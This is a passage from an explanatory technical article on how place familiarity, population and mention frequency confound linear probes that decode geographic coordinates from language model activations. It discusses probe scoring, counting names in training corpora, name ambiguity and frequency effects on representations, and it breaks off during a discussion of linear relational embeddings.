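# Place frequency and population as confounds when reading geographic coordinates from language models

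## How coordinates are read from a language model, and where familiarity enters

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It is never given a map, but its training text constantly mentions places, often alongside neighbouring towns, rivers, governments and weather. Researchers have asked whether the network ends up encoding where those places are. They usually test this with a coordinate probe, a regression (usually linear) that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from numbers inside the model. If the predictions are close to the true coordinates for places left out of the fitting, researchers take this as evidence that the model encodes location.

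Besides location, places differ in population, fame and how often they appear in text. Some have millions of inhabitants and appear every day, while others have a few hundred and hardly appear at all. Famous places also tend to be mentioned more often. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of times an entity appears in the published training text of OLMo, an open family of models, correlates strongly with its popularity on Wikipedia. Population, fame and mention counts can confound a probe score, meaning they can change it for reasons other than how the model encodes space. They all approximate familiarity, or how much a model has learned about a place. Researchers cannot observe familiarity directly, so they use proxies such as population, page views and mention counts.

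### Building a coordinate probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-2, a model family that Meta released in 2023, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the version with 7 billion parameters (7B) and 8,192 in the version with 70 billion (70B).

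Most later work starts from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023). They ran each place name through the model and saved the activation at the name's last token, at every layer. The choice of token matters because Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so only the activation at the last token can draw on the whole name. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) counted the tokens in Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures for Pythia, another open model family, and found that 97% of the names span more than one token, with a median of three.

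Gurnee and Tegmark also tried putting a question before the name, such as one asking for the place's latitude and longitude, but this made almost no difference to the score. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score more than they had expected. Whatever the probe picks up is therefore present without being requested, though unrelated text can disturb it.

The saved activations form a matrix $A$ with one row per place, and the true coordinates form a matrix $Y$ with two columns. The probe is a matrix of weights $W$ that turns the first into an estimate of the second. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted it by ridge regression:

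$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is necessary because a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate can fit chance patterns in its training places. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each candidate value by how well the probe predicts each training place when fitted to all the others. They then multiplied the activations of held-out places by $\hat{W}$ and compared the results with the true coordinates. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), which reused the dataset and the split to test a wider range of models, reports that 20% of the world places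 were held out.

Familiarity can affect this regression in two ways. Every training place counts equally in the squared error, so if most of them are famous, the weights are fitted mostly to famous places. The regression also uses any pattern in the activations that lowers the error, even if it is unrelated to geography.

### What the scores measure

The usual score is R², the share of variance in the true coordinates that the predictions account for on held-out places. For one coordinate, with true values $y_i$, predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and mean $\bar{y}$, it is

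$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. Guessing the mean position for every place scores 0, and a probe that does worse scores below 0. Because R² measures error relative to the spread of the places in the sample, it depends on which places are sampled as well as on how far the predictions miss. Errors of 10 km barely lower R² when the places are spread across the world, but drastically lower it when they are all in one city.

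Distance error, the distance in kilometres between the predicted and true points, avoids that dependence. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) averaged it over cities and reported averages between 2,500 and 5,000 km for the older and smaller models it tested. Barenholtz reports the median instead. On the world places he could match to a Wikipedia-based vector, Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, with a median error of 758 km, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. R² can therefore be near 0.9 even when many places are put in the wrong country.

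The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about which representation is better. In the same comparison, Pythia-2.8B and a set of fixed vectors learned from Wikipedia had nearly equal R², with 0.77 and 0.81 on the two coordinates for Pythia-2.8B and 0.79 on both for the fixed vectors. But the median error was 1,192 km for Pythia-2.8B and 2,448 km for the fixed vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a minority of badly misplaced places can lower it while barely changing the median. If those places are mostly obscure, R² will be more sensitive than the median error to how many obscure places the sample contains.

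Gurnee and Tegmark add a third measure, the proximity error, on the ground that 500 km is a much worse miss on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. Take a place $i$ with true point $y_i$ and prediction $\hat{y}_i$, and write $d$ for distance. Its proximity error is the share of all $n$ entities whose predictions lie closer to $y_i$ than its own prediction does:

$$\text{PE}_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,j : d(\hat{y}_j, y_i) < d(\hat{y}_i, y_i)\,\}$$

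A value of 0 is perfect, and chance gives 0.5. Llama-2-7B scored 0.071 on world places, averaged over countries, and 0.331 on New York City places, averaged over boroughs. The measure adjusts for crowding, but it also depends on the sample, because adding places to a region increases the number of nearby places each one is compared with.

### The 2023 results

Gurnee and Tegmark built three collections of places. The world set has 39,585 entries, including cities, lakes and buildings. They took these from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, after removing little-read articles. The United States set has 29,997 entries, including counties, colleges and zip codes. The New York City set has 19,838 entries from the city government's list of points of interest, such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The table gives the R² of linear probes at 60% of the model's depth, which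 is about layer 19 of 32 in the 7B model.

| Places | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher throughout. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the world scores by no more than 0.02 and lowered the New York scores. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the information, where it exists, is linearly decodable. They concluded that the models learn linear representations of space and have "basic ingredients of a world model".

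"Language Models Represent Space and Time" already explains these numbers partly by familiarity. New York was expected to come last because most of its places are obscure. The paper also suggests that Llama-2 may have beaten Pythia by a wide margin because it was trained on 2 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comparison isolates familiarity. The New York places also differ from the world places in scale, type and style of name, and the two model families differ in more than the amount of training text.

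The New York score is also easy to misread because R² measures error only relative to the sample's spread. The typical error is about $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ of that spread, which for the 7B model is 34% for the world and 88% for New York. The spread is thousands of kilometres for the world's places and perhaps ten for New York's, so the New York probe's typical error is far smaller in kilometres. Its low R² means that the probe adds little to knowing that a place is in New York, not that the model lacks information about where the place is.

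Later work has closely reproduced the measurements. Barenholtz obtained 0.87 on the world places with Llama-2-7B, against the published 0.88, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, obtained 0.218 on New York, against 0.219. Both dispute the interpretation. Garg argues that a raw R² has no fixed meaning until one knows how much of it could be obtained from simple inputs, such as the letters of the name, without the model.

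Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge a separate limit, which is that a probe can decode information the model never uses. To address it, they looked for individual neurons whose weights align with the probe's directions and switched some of them off to see which predictions got worse. That work concerns what the model does with spatial information, while familiarity raises the more basic question of what a good probe score is evidence of.

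### Four ways familiarity can move a score

Aldermouth is a hypothetical English port at 51° north with 300,000 inhabitants, a well-known football club and a frequently visited Wikipedia article. Villa Tresmares, also hypothetical, is a settlement of 900 people at 43° south, in the Argentine province of Chubut, with an article that almost nobody opens. A coordinate probe misses Aldermouth by 200 km and Villa Tresmares by 3,000 km. Familiarity could contribute to this difference in four ways.

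The simplest explanation for why the probe locates Aldermouth more accurately than Villa Tresmares is that the model has learned more about Aldermouth. Its training text mentioned the port thousands of times, next to neighbouring towns and the English Channel, but mentioned Villa Tresmares only a handful of times. The activation for Aldermouth then holds a good estimate of its position, while the activation for Villa Tresmares holds a poor one. Familiarity is then a moderator, meaning that it changes how accurately the probe locates a place but does not itself indicate where the place is. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect this effect, since it reports that linear representations of factual relations in general are associated with frequent mention in the training text.

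If the model encodes Aldermouth's position better than that of Villa Tresmares, the difference is a fact about the model, and no correction should remove it. Reporting it may be useful to someone who wants to know where the model's geography is unreliable. It would be a mistake, though, to quote the accuracy for Aldermouth as if it held for places in general.

The choice of test places produces that same mistake without any change in the model. Suppose every well-known town has the same error as Aldermouth and every obscure town has the same error as Villa Tresmares. A test set with nine well-known towns for each obscure one gives a mean error of 480 km, while the reverse proportions give 2,720 km. Earlier probing studies lean towards familiar places. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, observe that these studies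 mainly examine places that researchers assume to be in the training data. The effect on R² is harder to predict than the effect on mean error. Well-known places may cluster on the map, which reduces the spread in the denominator of R² and can lower R² even as the errors get smaller.

A third possibility is that popularity is a shortcut, a signal that correlates with location and so lets a probe get a positive R² without spatial information. Suppose the activations encode how well known a place is but contain no geography, and the sample is split evenly between well-known and obscure places. The well-known places have an average latitude of 45° north and the obscure ones 15° north, with a standard deviation of 25° within each half. A probe that uses only the popularity signal will predict 45° for a well-known place like Aldermouth and 15° for an obscure one like Villa Tresmares. Its R² on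 latitude will be about 0.26, because the difference between the halves accounts for 225 of the 850 squared degrees of variance.

Probes can read information about a city's population from a language model's activations. Liétard and colleagues trained probes for population and for coordinates on the same vectors for 3,527 cities. Their linear probe for population cut squared error by 40% to 63%, depending on the model, relative to an identical probe trained on shuffled populations. This result does not show whether coordinate probes use the population information.

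If the activations encode only how famous a place is, and fame correlates with latitude in the sample, a probe can still predict latitude from them. The probe's score is correct for that sample, but it doesn't show that the model encodes where the place is. The same activations would not predict latitude in a sample where fame and latitude were unrelated.

A probe can also place a town using clues in its name. The ending "-mouth" suggests the English coast and "Villa" suggests the Spanish-speaking world, so the words in a name, and the text they usually appear in, can point to a region even if the model has learned nothing about the town. These clues can be stronger for obscure places. About a quarter of the entries in Gurnee and Tegmark's world set came with a state or province attached, many of them because the place was obscure or its name ambiguous, and the researchers moved this label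 to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Villa Tresmares would become "Chubut's Villa Tresmares", and the probe could place it by analogy with other entries from Chubut. Aldermouth would have no such label, so names can favour the obscure town and partly hide how little the model has learned about it.

With only these two towns, we can't tell whether the model knows one location better or the probe is just relying on popularity. The popularity-only probe misses Aldermouth by 6° of latitude and Villa Tresmares by 58°, the same pattern we would expect if the model had learned Aldermouth's position but not Villa Tresmares's. It would help to add a town in northern Finland that is as obscure as Villa Tresmares and whose name doesn't hint at its location. A probe that relies on popularity would put this town at the same latitude as Villa Tresmares, while a probe that reads even a weak trace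 of position would put it further north.

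## Measuring how often a model has met a place

To test whether familiarity explains a probe's errors, researchers would ideally use each place's entity frequency, which is how often the model's training text mentions that particular place. They can estimate it by counting names in that text, which is more direct than using a substitute such as Wikipedia page views or population. But counting is possible for only a few models, and many names are ambiguous. The substitutes work for any model, but they measure readers or residents rather than mentions in the text.

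### Counting a name in the training text

An exact string count is the number of times a name such as "Aldermouth" occurs in the training corpus. To get this count, a researcher needs the corpus, which is unavailable for most models, and a way to search trillions of tokens without rescanning them all for each name.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built a search index for ten corpora. They used Elasticsearch, a search engine that stores, for every word, a list of the documents containing it. A query can combine several names with AND or OR, and it returns the matching documents and the number of occurrences. Document counts and occurrence counts can differ a lot, because a gazetteer that lists Aldermouth fifty times is still one document. The analyses ran on a machine with 224 processors and 882 GB of memory, with a separate cluster for the index. Building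 the index therefore takes far more computing than looking up a name afterwards.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a different kind of index, the suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows. All the positions where "Aldermouth" begins are therefore adjacent, and a binary search finds the first and last. The distance between them gives the count, so counting a common name takes hardly longer than counting a rare one. The index needs seven bytes per token, or about 2.7 terabytes for the Pile, a widely used open corpus, and it can stay on disk. Anyone can query the public copies over the internet, usually in a fraction of a second.

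Neither tool shows when a name appeared during training. To find this out, Merullo and colleagues, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, searched the training batches, the groups of fixed-length token sequences that a model processes at each step. They looked for about 10,000 terms in roughly 2 trillion tokens of Dolma, the corpus used to train the early OLMo models. The search took about a day on 900 processors.

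Batch counts also match the model's training input more closely. Training cuts long documents into pieces, so two names at opposite ends of a document may never appear in the same piece. This made little difference. When Merullo and colleagues compared their counts of paired names with those from the Elazar index, the slope was 0.94 rather than 1 because searching whole documents slightly overcounts pairs. For GPT-J, an older open model whose exact batches they did not have, they used the Elazar index alone.

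An exact count is only possible if the index covers the same text that the model was trained on. The table lists the main matches between indexes and models, with sizes from infini-gram's documentation, *API Endpoint*, as of June 2026. Infini-gram mini is a related tool that matches characters instead of tokens.

| Corpus | Size in tokens | Open models trained on it | Where to search it |
|---|---|---|---|
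| C4 | 198 billion | T5 | What's In My Big Data, infini-gram |
| The Pile | 383 billion | Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | What's In My Big Data, infini-gram, infini-gram mini |
| RedPajama | 1.39 trillion | RedPajama-INCITE | What's In My Big Data, infini-gram |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.60 trillion | OLMo (2024 versions) | What's In My Big Data, infini-gram |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | 4.58 trillion | OLMo 2 | infini-gram |

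The newest models with their own index on that list belong to the OLMo 2 generation, which dates from late 2024 and early 2025. In November 2025, Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced the next generation, again with public training data, and named Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as other fully open models. The June 2026 list has no index under the name Olmo 3, Marin or Apertus. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the size of Olmo 3's training corpus, Dolma 3, as about 9.3 trillion tokens. At seven bytes per token, its index would take up about 65 terabytes.

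Two further releases are newer than the list. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported in September 2026 on K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small models in the tradition of Pythia in November 2026, with 1,707 checkpoints saved during their training. Both releases include the training data, so a researcher could count place names by searching the text directly. Olmicro would be easier to start with because its smallest model was trained on 423 billion tokens in its main training stage, about a fifth of what Merullo and colleagues searched.

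Llama-2, which has the best-known coordinate probe scores, is missing from the table because Meta has not published its training text. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) notes that the same is true of most frontier models, and that open collections such as Dolma, DCLM and FineWeb can serve as partial proxies. Researchers usually substitute RedPajama for the first Llama's training data, but Elazar and colleagues note that even this match is inexact.

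In sample queries from the two tools' documentation, the phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama (infini-gram) and 3,202,538 times in DCLM (infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*). DCLM is about three times as large, so the rates are 1.7 occurrences per million tokens in RedPajama and 0.7 in DCLM. If the rate of a common and fairly unambiguous name can differ by a factor of more than two between open corpora, counts from either are only a rough guide to how often a name appeared in Llama-2's training data.

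Repeated text makes counts hard to interpret even with the right corpus. Elazar and colleagues found that duplicates make up more than 60% of the documents in the Pile and about half of those in RedPajama. They attribute the Pile's duplicates to deliberate oversampling of some sources. The copies belong in the count if the model was trained on them too. But a string count treats a hundred copies of one page about a town the same as a hundred different sentences about it, and a model probably learns less from the copies.

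### Names with more than one meaning

Godey and colleagues did not count place names because a search for a name can also find an ordinary word. Their example is Fully, a Swiss town whose name is also an English adverb. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a corpus mentions the town 1,000 times and contains the adverb 10 million times. A search that ignores capitalization would return a count about 10,000 times too high. Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, so a search for "Fully" would exclude most of the adverbs, but not those at the start of sentences or in headings. If 2% of the adverbs are capitalized, the search would return 201,000 matches, of which only 1,000 refer to the town.

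A string count overstates how often a small town is mentioned if the town shares its name with a famous city, even when the count is case-sensitive. Paris, Texas, has about 25,000 inhabitants, but a count of "Paris" includes every mention of the French capital. Gurnee and Tegmark had a similar problem in their United States dataset, where 31 counties are called Washington. They removed duplicate city and county names unless one place had twice the population of the next largest with the same name. That rule compares only American places, so it would keep Paris, Texas, which is more than twice as large as the next American Paris, and the town's string count would still mostly reflect mentions of the French capital.

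The same ambiguity affects the probe's input. If the model receives only the name "Paris", the activation at its last token probably reflects the French city. Paris, Texas, could then look like a very familiar place that the probe locates badly, even though neither the count nor the activation is about the town.

Counts of exact name matches can also be too low. A search for "Saint Petersburg" misses "St. Petersburg" and "Leningrad", and a search for "Florence" misses "Firenze". Famous places tend to have more alternative names and abbreviations, so this error may narrow the measured gap between famous and obscure places. Shared names also raise the counts of obscure places with famous namesakes.

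Counting disambiguated mentions is the obvious remedy. An entity linker is software that uses the words around each name to identify which place, person or thing it refers to. In principle, counting the linked mentions gives entity frequency for any model with published training text. Godey and colleagues decided against this because linking a large corpus takes a lot of computation and could carry over the linker's own biases. Bias is a particular worry here. If a linker assigns doubtful mentions of "Paris" to the best-known candidate, its mistakes depend on fame, which the count is supposed to measure.

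A less laborious version would be to check a random sample of the matches by hand and multiply the total number of matches by the fraction that refer to the intended place. This should work for a name like "Cambridge", if the English and American cities each account for a good share of the mentions. It would fail for Fully, because only one match in 201 refers to the town. A sample of 200 would contain one such match on average, and more than a third of samples that size would contain none.

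### Counting the place together with its country

Another way to handle the ambiguity is to count only passages that mention both the place and its country, such as "Fully" near "Switzerland". Merullo and colleagues used this method for facts in general, counting each training sequence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact as one mention of it. They cite earlier work that found this approximation quite accurate. For geography, the method also picks out text that could teach a model where a place is. The country is not always the best term to pair with the place, since "Texas" would separate Paris, Texas, from Paris, France, better than "United States" would.

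Like string counts, paired counts require the training text, but with a ready-made index they take little more work. By default, Infini-gram counts two terms as a pair if at most 100 tokens lie between them, and users can extend this to 1,000. When a term has more than 50,000 matches, the tool estimates the count from a random subset of 50,000 documents, which can miss obscure towns with common names. If a term occurs in 10 million documents and only 200 of them concern the town, the subset will contain one of those on average. According to the documentation, a combination of simple words can get a count of zero for this reason. Users can raise the 50,000 limit to 500,000, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

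Pairing a place name with its country still lets in some wrong matches. An advertisement that begins "Fully furnished flat in Geneva, Switzerland" counts as a match without mentioning the town of Fully. Missed mentions are probably a more serious error, because writers name the country when they expect readers not to know the place. An article about Paris rarely needs to add "France", and an article in a Swiss regional newspaper may never mention Switzerland. A paired count therefore misses a different share of mentions for each place, and it probably understates how much more often the most famous places are mentioned.

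### Counting country names

Godey and colleagues avoided ambiguous town names by counting the name of the country each place is in. They found 15 million exact matches in a 3.5-million-document extract of the Pile, covering 98% of the countries in Gurnee and Tegmark's world set. They chose the Pile because the Pythia models they were testing were trained on it.

Country names are frequent enough for a small sample to be useful. The extract contains about 1.7% of the Pile's 211 million documents but has more than four country names per document. It would be far too small for towns. A town mentioned 60 times in the whole Pile would appear once on average in an extract of this size. Even if its mentions were scattered at random, it would be missing from more than a third of such extracts.

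The method needs no entity linker, but some country names are ambiguous. Georgia is also an American state, Jordan and Chad are also first names, and "turkey" is also a bird. A character-level search for "Niger" also finds "Nigeria", and "Guinea" occurs inside the names of Equatorial Guinea and Papua New Guinea. These errors affect only a few countries, which researchers can check one at a time.

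The count does not distinguish between places within a country. Zurich and Fully get the same value because both are in Switzerland. If a probe does better on places in frequently mentioned countries, the reason could be that those places appear more often in the text, or that the text contains more information about the country and its regions in general. The count also depends on location by construction, because places with the same value are mostly in the same country.

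Godey and colleagues also compared the counts with population and found a correlation of +0.52 between a country's population and the number of times its name appears. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common in a linear fit:

$$r^2 = 0.52^2 \approx 0.27, \qquad 1 - r^2 \approx 0.73$$

Population therefore leaves about 73% of the variance in name counts unexplained in this fit. Predicting name counts from population still gives a typical error of $\sqrt{0.73}$, or 85%, of the error from guessing the average every time. The correlation is far too strong to be chance (p = 3 × 10⁻²³), but population is a poor substitute for a name count, and adjusting for population alone would leave much of the variation in mentions unaccounted for.

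The figure describes countries, so the correlation for towns could be higher or lower. Godey and colleagues do not report whether they took logarithms before calculating the correlation. If they used raw values, China and India will have strongly influenced the result.

### Page views, links and population

Wikipedia page views are available for any place with an article and can be used with any model, including those with secret training data. Gurnee and Tegmark used them to decide which places they should expect a language model to know. They kept world places whose English article had at least 5,000 views in total from 2018 through 2020, a threshold of fewer than five views a day.

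Each Wikipedia article covers one place, so page views avoid the ambiguity of names. Uses of the adverb "fully" don't add to the views for the place called Fully, and Paris, Texas, has its own page. Wikipedia popularity also correlates with mention counts in OLMo's training text, which supports using page views.

Page views measure what people look up, not how often texts mention a place. A television series or a disaster can send readers to the page of a village that few texts mention, and views from 2018 to 2020 may poorly reflect text written over several decades. Language adds a more systematic error. Gurnee and Tegmark note that relying on English Wikipedia skews their data towards the English-speaking world. A Brazilian city whose residents read about it in Portuguese will look more obscure than an American city of the same size. That may be roughly right for a model trained mostly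 on English text, but it could be quite wrong for a multilingual model.

The number of other Wikipedia articles that link to a place's article is a possible alternative to page views. It reflects how often editors mention the place, so it is closer to a count of mentions in text, and it doesn't jump when the place is in the news. But many Wikipedia articles carry a standard box of links to related pages. If every municipality in a Swiss canton has a box listing all the others, each gains dozens of links even if no one has written about it.

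Population is the easiest measure to obtain, but the least directly related to how often a place appears in text. It can be used with any model, and Gurnee and Tegmark's data already include an estimate for many places. They also used it to filter out American cities with fewer than 500 people and most zip codes with fewer than 10,000. But lakes, bridges and cathedrals have no population, so any analysis based on it covers only part of the world dataset.

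A place's population depends on where its boundary is drawn. The City of London has around 10,000 residents, while the Chinese municipality of Chongqing has more than 30 million across an area about the size of Austria. People also write about places for reasons other than population. Gettysburg in Pennsylvania has fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, but much has been written about the battle fought there, whereas many Asian cities with over a million people rarely appear in English text. Zip codes are an extreme case, because thousands of people may live in one that nobody has written about.

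### Why researchers take logarithms

Mention counts, page views and populations vary enormously, and a few places account for most of the total. On the raw scale, those few places determine any correlation. For example, Villa Tresmares has 900 inhabitants, Aldermouth has 300,000, and a metropolis might have 9 million. The difference between Villa Tresmares and Aldermouth is 3% of the full range on the raw scale but 63% on a logarithmic scale, so taking logarithms lets the analysis distinguish a village from a sizeable port.

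The logarithm also fits a plausible view of learning, in which going from 10 mentions to 100 matters about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Another 90 mentions of a place that already has a million should make no noticeable difference.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, provide some related evidence. They put 44 questions to 32 models in 12 languages, choosing questions whose answer depends on the country and leaving the country out. Asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, for instance, a model that answers 911 is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain. For each country $c$ that shares a language with others, they calculated a regional bias:

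$$B_R(c) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(c)}{P_{\text{exp}}(c)}$$

Here $P_{\text{obs}}(c)$ is the country's share of the matches between the model's answers and the correct local answers, and $P_{\text{exp}}(c)$ is the share it would have if the answers followed the data set. A ratio above 1 means the models' answers are biased towards the country. Mor-Lan and colleagues averaged the ratio over all models and compared it with the number of people in each country who speak the language. The logarithm of that number accounted for 41% of the variance in regional bias, and the raw number for 14%. A tenfold increase in speakers was associated with an increase of 0.19 in the ratio.

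This result concerns which country a model defaults to when it answers a question, and involves no activations or coordinates. A model can give the Mexican answer even when it has learned the Bolivian one. The result supports using logarithms only by analogy, as a case where a model's behaviour relates to population size by order of magnitude.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the usual solution is to add one to every count before taking the logarithm. A place with no matches then gets the value 0, whether it is absent from the training data or appears there under a spelling the search missed.

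Taking logarithms also makes some counting errors harmless. If duplicates double every count, each logarithm rises by the same amount and no correlation changes. An ambiguous name distorts only its own count, so that error remains. In the invented example, Fully should have a base-10 logarithm of 3.0, but even the case-sensitive search gives it 5.3, the value for a place with 200 times as many mentions.

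## How repeated mention shapes what a model encodes about a place

Mention counts matter for a coordinate probe only if mentions change what the model encodes. Suppose the training text contains "Aldermouth, a port on the English Channel". The model uses its activation at the end of the name to predict the words that follow. If it gives "port" a low probability, gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The next time the name appears, its activation makes "port" a little more likely.

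Other passages mention Aldermouth alongside neighbouring towns, a ferry to France or the English courts, with a similar effect. After thousands of mentions, the activation carries many associations. Barenholtz points out that places in the same country share a language, a currency, institutions and neighbours, so these associations indicate roughly where a place is even if no passage gives its coordinates.

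A simplified model shows how a linear probe could use them. Suppose the activation is a sum of directions $v_k$, one for each association, such as the English Channel, with strengths $m_k$. A probe with weights $w$ and intercept $b$ then predicts the latitude

$$\hat{y} = b + w^\top \sum_k m_k v_k = b + \sum_k m_k\,(w^\top v_k)$$

Each association moves the predicted latitude north or south in proportion to its strength. Villa Tresmares is mentioned only a few times, so its associations with Patagonia are weak and its predicted latitude stays near $b$, roughly the average latitude of the probe's training places. Its few mentions may also be unrepresentative. If most come from one list of Spanish place names, the activation could associate it with Spain.

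Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical reason why such associations could produce coordinates. They start from the observation that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that this kind of symmetry determines the geometry of word vectors learned from co-occurrence, and they report that the predictions match large language models. One of the patterns they seek to explain is that cities' latitudes and longitudes can be decoded linearly. For cities the symmetry can only be approximate, because London and Paris appear together far more often than two villages the same distance apart. Adjusting for how common each name is would remove much of that difference, but estimates for rare names would still be noisier.

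### Names split into several tokens

A very common name like "Paris" may have its own token, whose input vector can store information about the city. Tokenizers usually split a rare name into fragments. If a tokenizer splits "Aldermouth" into "Al", "der" and "mouth", each fragment also occurs in many unrelated words, so none of their input vectors can be specific to the town. Later layers have to combine the fragments through attention, the mechanism that lets the activation at one token draw on earlier tokens. If the training data rarely mentions the town, the model has had little training in recognising that combination.

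Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) showed in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* that city names are unevenly represented in the vocabulary of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The vocabulary includes words that occurred more than roughly 10,000 times in BERT's training text. Among cities with over 100,000 inhabitants, 39% of those in North America and 27% of those in Europe had their own token, compared with fewer than 6% on the other continents. The vocabulary included 46 of the United Kingdom's 67 large cities and 2 of Nigeria's 92. Whether a name stays whole or is split into several tokens therefore depends on the city's region as well as its size.

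At layer 0, before any attention, the activation at a name's last token is that token's input vector. Barenholtz's probe on these vectors from Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude on the world places. Averaging the input vectors of all the tokens in a name raised this only to 0.53 and 0.60, while a probe at layer 24 reached 0.88 for both. Most of the improvement therefore comes from processing the tokens together, rather than from having access to all of them. But these scores cover all names at once, so they don't show whether splitting a name into several tokens makes rare places harder to locate.

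### Interference from a famous namesake

Suppose there is a second Aldermouth, a small town in Ontario, and the training text mentions the English port 5,000 times and the Canadian town 50 times. Both names have the same tokens, so their mentions adjust many of the same weights. In a full passage, earlier words such as "Ontario" let the model distinguish the two. The name alone would mostly evoke the English port, just as "Paris" mostly evokes the French city rather than the one in Texas. A coordinate probe applied to the name alone would therefore misplace the Canadian town by more than 5,000 km, even if the model encodes the town's position well when the context identifies it.

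This error differs from one caused by too little training. Another 50 mentions of the Canadian town would probably help the model when the context shows which town is meant, but barely change the activation for the name alone. Adding "Ontario" to the input would identify the town but also reveal its location. A description such as "the paper-mill town of Aldermouth" would be a fairer test, as long as paper mills are not typical of one region.

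Fixed vectors give a rough idea of how much identifying the right place could matter. Barenholtz's Wikipedia vectors, one per article, reached an R² of 0.79 on both coordinates. Averaging the vectors for the words in each name, learned from the same text, gave only 0.61 and 0.66. Namesakes can explain only part of this gap, because averaging also loses information about names that refer to a single place. No one appears to have measured how much of a language model's error on obscure places comes from famous namesakes.

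### What frequency did to BERT's representations

Well before researchers probed Llama-2, they knew that a word's frequency affects its representation. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (2022) cites earlier findings that fixed word vectors encode whether a word is common or rare. Zhou and colleagues extended the question to BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence.

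Zhou and colleagues first trained classifiers to identify a word from one of its vectors, using a single example of each word. Rare words were easier to identify. The error rate was 3% for words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences in the training text and 40% for words with more than 10 million. One reason is that the vectors of common words vary more between sentences. For a sample of 500 words, they measured the radius of the smallest sphere that contains ten vectors of the same word, and found that it correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency (a correlation of 0.63).

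Country names followed the same pattern. The names of countries in Africa, Oceania, and Central America and the Caribbean had spheres 10% to 15% smaller than those of North American countries, even when Zhou and colleagues put every name into identical sentences. BERT's vectors for less-mentioned countries were also more similar to those of other countries. In the identical sentences, North American countries had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with an average of 5 other countries, compared with 31 for South American countries.

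A rare name can therefore be easy to recognise even though its vector contains little information about how the place differs from others. If the vectors for two countries are nearly parallel, a probe has less information to distinguish them. But Zhou and colleagues did not predict coordinates, and BERT is far smaller than the models in later probing studies. Their results suggest that frequency could matter here, but they do not measure its effect on coordinate predictions.

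### Co-mention and the linear encoding of facts

The closest evidence from more recent models concerns factual relations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues studied 25 of them, including a country's capital, a company's chief executive and a person's mother. They tested OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they used eight checkpoints spanning 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens.

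They asked whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's processing of a whole relation. Take the prompt "The capital of France is". In a middle layer the model has an activation $s$ for France, and at the end of the prompt it has a final activation $o$, from which it predicts "Paris". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. A linear relational embedding approximates them with one matrix $W$ and one offset $b$ for all countries:

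$$o = F(s,c) \approx Ws + b, \qquad W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right]$$

Here $F$ is the model's computation and $c$ is the rest of the prompt. The derivative describes how each number in $o$ changes with a small change in each number in $s$, and $W$ is the derivative's average over eight examples.

To test whether the map captures something the model uses, Merullo and colleagues ran it in reverse. They calculated how to change the activation for France so that the model would name the capital of another country, such as Peru, and checked whether it did. The causality score is the proportion of these edits that work. They treated a relation as nearly perfectly linear if it scored above 0.9.

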